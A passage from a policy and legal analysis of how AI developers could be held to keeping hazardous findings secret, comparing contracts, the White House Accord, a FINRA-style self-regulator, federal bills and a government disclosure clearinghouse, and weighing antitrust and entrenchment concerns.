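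A court order can't undo a publication, so a contract between developers would have to deter it. US courts enforce a sum agreed in advance only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss. A leaked method for attacking hospitals would mainly harm hospitals and patients, who aren't parties to the contract. Courts also won't enforce a contract that violates competition law.

The other penalty is exclusion from a group such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose published rules allow members to share findings but don't require them to keep those findings secret. Expelling a member can create problems under antitrust law. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that expelling a member from a buying cooperative wasn't automatically illegal, but that it could be if the group controlled something rivals needed to compete. As the Forum's findings become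 more valuable, exclusion becomes a stronger threat, but the Forum would also have to justify using it more carefully.

Fines can make up for poor detection. In the earlier example, a firm gains 2 by secretly using a finding, but if its rivals catch it, they withdraw and it loses 8 over later rounds. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is only 0.8. A fine of 12 would raise it to 0.1 × (12 + 8), or 2, which cancels the gain. For the exceptional finding worth 20, the fine would have to be 192. If evaluators inside the companies raised the chance of detection to 50%, a fine of 32 would be enough. Good access to the companies therefore lets an enforcer use much smaller penalties, which matters because the penalties needed with poor access would be too large for any voluntary agreement.

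### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four commitments. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

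None of the four commitments concerns sharing a hazardous finding with rivals or withholding one from the public. The companies could raise the subject at the meetings on standards, but they haven't promised to. The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Deutscher (2026) observed in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices.

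*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have since agreed to form their monitoring teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls a month later. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Jay Clayton, who reminded Anthropic and OpenAI on December 5 of their commitments under the Accord, chairs the government task force that agreed these dates, and Ferguson is one of its vice-chairs. Both men have other powers over the companies, so the companies may find it hard to refuse a request from the task force.

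An auditor could help enforce secrecy by checking who has opened a file or whether engineers have used a forbidden method. But the Accord's auditors will report to the board of the company they audit, so rivals would not learn of a breach unless the companies agree otherwise.

### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

A self-regulatory body, which an industry sets up to write and apply rules for its members, could have more power. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan relayed reports that the Authority's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reporting and certification of outside auditors.

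One model for holding developers to an agreement is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA is a private body, but its power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. A broker who dislikes the rules generally can't resign and keep trading. FINRA can inspect members' records, fine them and bar people from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

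An AI developer could resign from the Standards Authority and keep releasing models. The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but Stan reported that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without a statute, the Authority could still withdraw its approval from a member that published a shared finding, but this would matter only if customers, insurers or governments required that approval. The founders could not simply agree to cut off companies that ignored the rules, because in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) the Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who had organised a boycott of shops selling copies of their designs.

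Congress could supply the missing enforcement power. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a paper by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier on whether such a regulator would be constitutional. FINRA already faces that question. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a firm before the government had reviewed the decision. An AI regulator might have to wait for a similar review, which would make it too slow to prevent a leak, though it could still punish one.

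Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepted a narrow role for industry bodies but argued that they can't replace public oversight. For hazardous findings, an industry body might handle technical work well, such as defining a severe jailbreak or setting the length of an embargo. It would be badly placed to decide whether its own members were withholding a finding because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

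### The federal bills and the limits of compulsory secrecy

According to Transformer, three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

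Evaluators inside the companies would be much more likely than rivals to notice secret use of a dangerous method, and a blocked release could cost a developer more than any fine in the state laws. But these powers mainly apply to models, and a company can publish an attack without releasing a model.

A law that forbade publication would face a serious challenge under the First Amendment, which makes American courts very reluctant to block publication in advance. In 1979, a judge did block an article on the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive* for about six months, but the government dropped the case after others had published similar information. A contract avoids much of this difficulty, because a company can agree to limits on its own speech that the government might not be able to impose.

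### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

A June 2024 proposal for the coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, which can help both attackers and defenders, would make a government office the central recipient of reports. It adapts the way security researchers report software flaws, and would give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of a capability.

Suppose a developer discovers before release that its new model can break into hospital systems. The developer, as the "finder", would report this to a coordinator within the US government, voluntarily or because a law required it. Outside researchers and government testers could send reports too. The coordinator would decide which reports deserved attention and pass them to a working group of "defenders", led by an agency responsible for that type of risk. The group would study the capability and organise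 a response. Health officials might help hospitals strengthen their systems, other developers could test their own models, and companies that rent out computing power could watch for misuse. The developer might also let defenders use the model to find the hospitals' weaknesses before attackers did.

This would work only if everyone knew what to report. If the definition were vague, some companies might overwhelm the coordinator with trivial reports to avoid liability, while others might withhold reports because they weren't sure the law protected them. The proposal recommended a common vocabulary for ranking reports and suggested that NIST, Carnegie Mellon University or the Frontier Model Forum could lead the work. It built on reporting rules in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so a clearinghouse would now need a new legal basis.

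A neutral receiver could see when companies report the same result, so none of them would have to ask its rivals. It could tell each company how many others hold the result without naming them or describing their methods. In the earlier calculation, six firms that each thought only one other had the finding would wrongly publish about 32% of the time. Knowing the correct number would let them set a more cautious threshold.

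The coordinator could also estimate how long a secret will last by comparing the flaws that different companies report. A high overlap would be a sign that outsiders with similar models will soon find the rest.

Reporting to a government also involves less legal risk than an agreement between competitors, because each company can decide on its own to report and to follow the government's advice. That may be how Anthropic and OpenAI came to withhold the cryptographic weaknesses, although neither has described the process.

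The clearinghouse would not force anyone to stay silent, and it would create a valuable target for spies. Its neutrality would depend on which agency ran it. An intelligence service that breaks into computers has a reason to leave flaws unfixed, and companies may hesitate to report to an office that can also restrict their products, as the government did with Fable 5 in June 2026. A civilian testing institute would be easier to trust. Experts still see a need for something like it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, reports interviews and a survey in which leaders in industry, government and civil society ranked trusted systems for sharing threats and incidents as the second most important priority in AI security.

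### Which developers each option leaves out

The options differ most in whom they apply to. The table includes the state laws and the EU's AI Act because they could punish a company for hiding a danger from the authorities, though they don't punish publication.

| Option | Who takes part | Who could detect a breach | What a breach costs | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, or exclusion from the Forum | The Forum's six members | The other members | Agreed damages, or no more shared findings | SpaceX's xAI, Chinese laboratories and most open-weight developers |
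| White House Accord | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic | Each company's auditor and board | Bad publicity and official displeasure | Microsoft, Amazon and foreign developers |
| Standards Authority | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and any others that join | Probably certified auditors | Not yet defined | Any developer that declines to join |
| California and New York laws | Large developers active in those states | State officials and whistleblowers | Fines starting at up to $1 million | Smaller developers |
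| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable models in the EU | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Developers that stay out of the EU market |
| Federal bills | Frontier developers under US law | Government evaluators | Possibly a blocked release | Developers beyond the reach of US law |
| Clearinghouse | Mainly US developers and researchers | The coordinator, if someone reports the breach | Nothing, unless Congress adds a penalty | Foreign developers |

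Only four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to both the Forum and the Accord. A Chinese laboratory that publishes its models' weights could ignore every American option. Only the EU's rules would give it a direct reason to report a danger, and only if it wanted European customers. American officials could still exchange warnings with the Chinese government, but that would require trust between governments, which no agreement among companies can create.

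### Whether enforcement would protect the incumbents

Critics think the companies want joint rules in order to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A body founded by three leading developers of closed models would write the tests that newcomers had to pass and certify the people who judged the results. Audits and board committees cost a large company little but could be a heavy burden for a startup. The founders would also warn one another about jailbreaks and flaws, which could make their products safer than those of companies not allowed to join.

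Companies in other industries have used standards committees to harm competitors. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held a standards body itself liable after employees of a leading maker of boiler safety devices used their influence in one of its committees to obtain a letter suggesting that a smaller rival's product was unsafe. The company's salespeople had shown the letter to customers. An AI developer on a similar committee could rate a jailbreak of a competitor's model as severe and a jailbreak of its own model as minor.

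The usual reply is that a startup would do as much harm as Google if it published a dangerous finding, such as a method for making a pathogen. Rules can also spare most startups. The main duties in the California and New York laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A common standard could even help small developers by saving them the cost of inventing their own tests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the effectiveness of a body modelled on FINRA would depend on how it was designed.

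Both sides have a point, but the risk of entrenchment varies with the kind of finding. An embargo on the hospital attack gives its members little commercial advantage, especially if outsiders receive the patch at the same time. If six companies agreed to keep an efficient training method to themselves, they would gain a large advantage, and calling the method hazardous would make the agreement look respectable. To guard against this, a regulator could require members to publish the rules for joining, give outside developers the defences that result from a shared finding, and let an independent panel whose members own no shares in any developer decide which methods are too dangerous to release.
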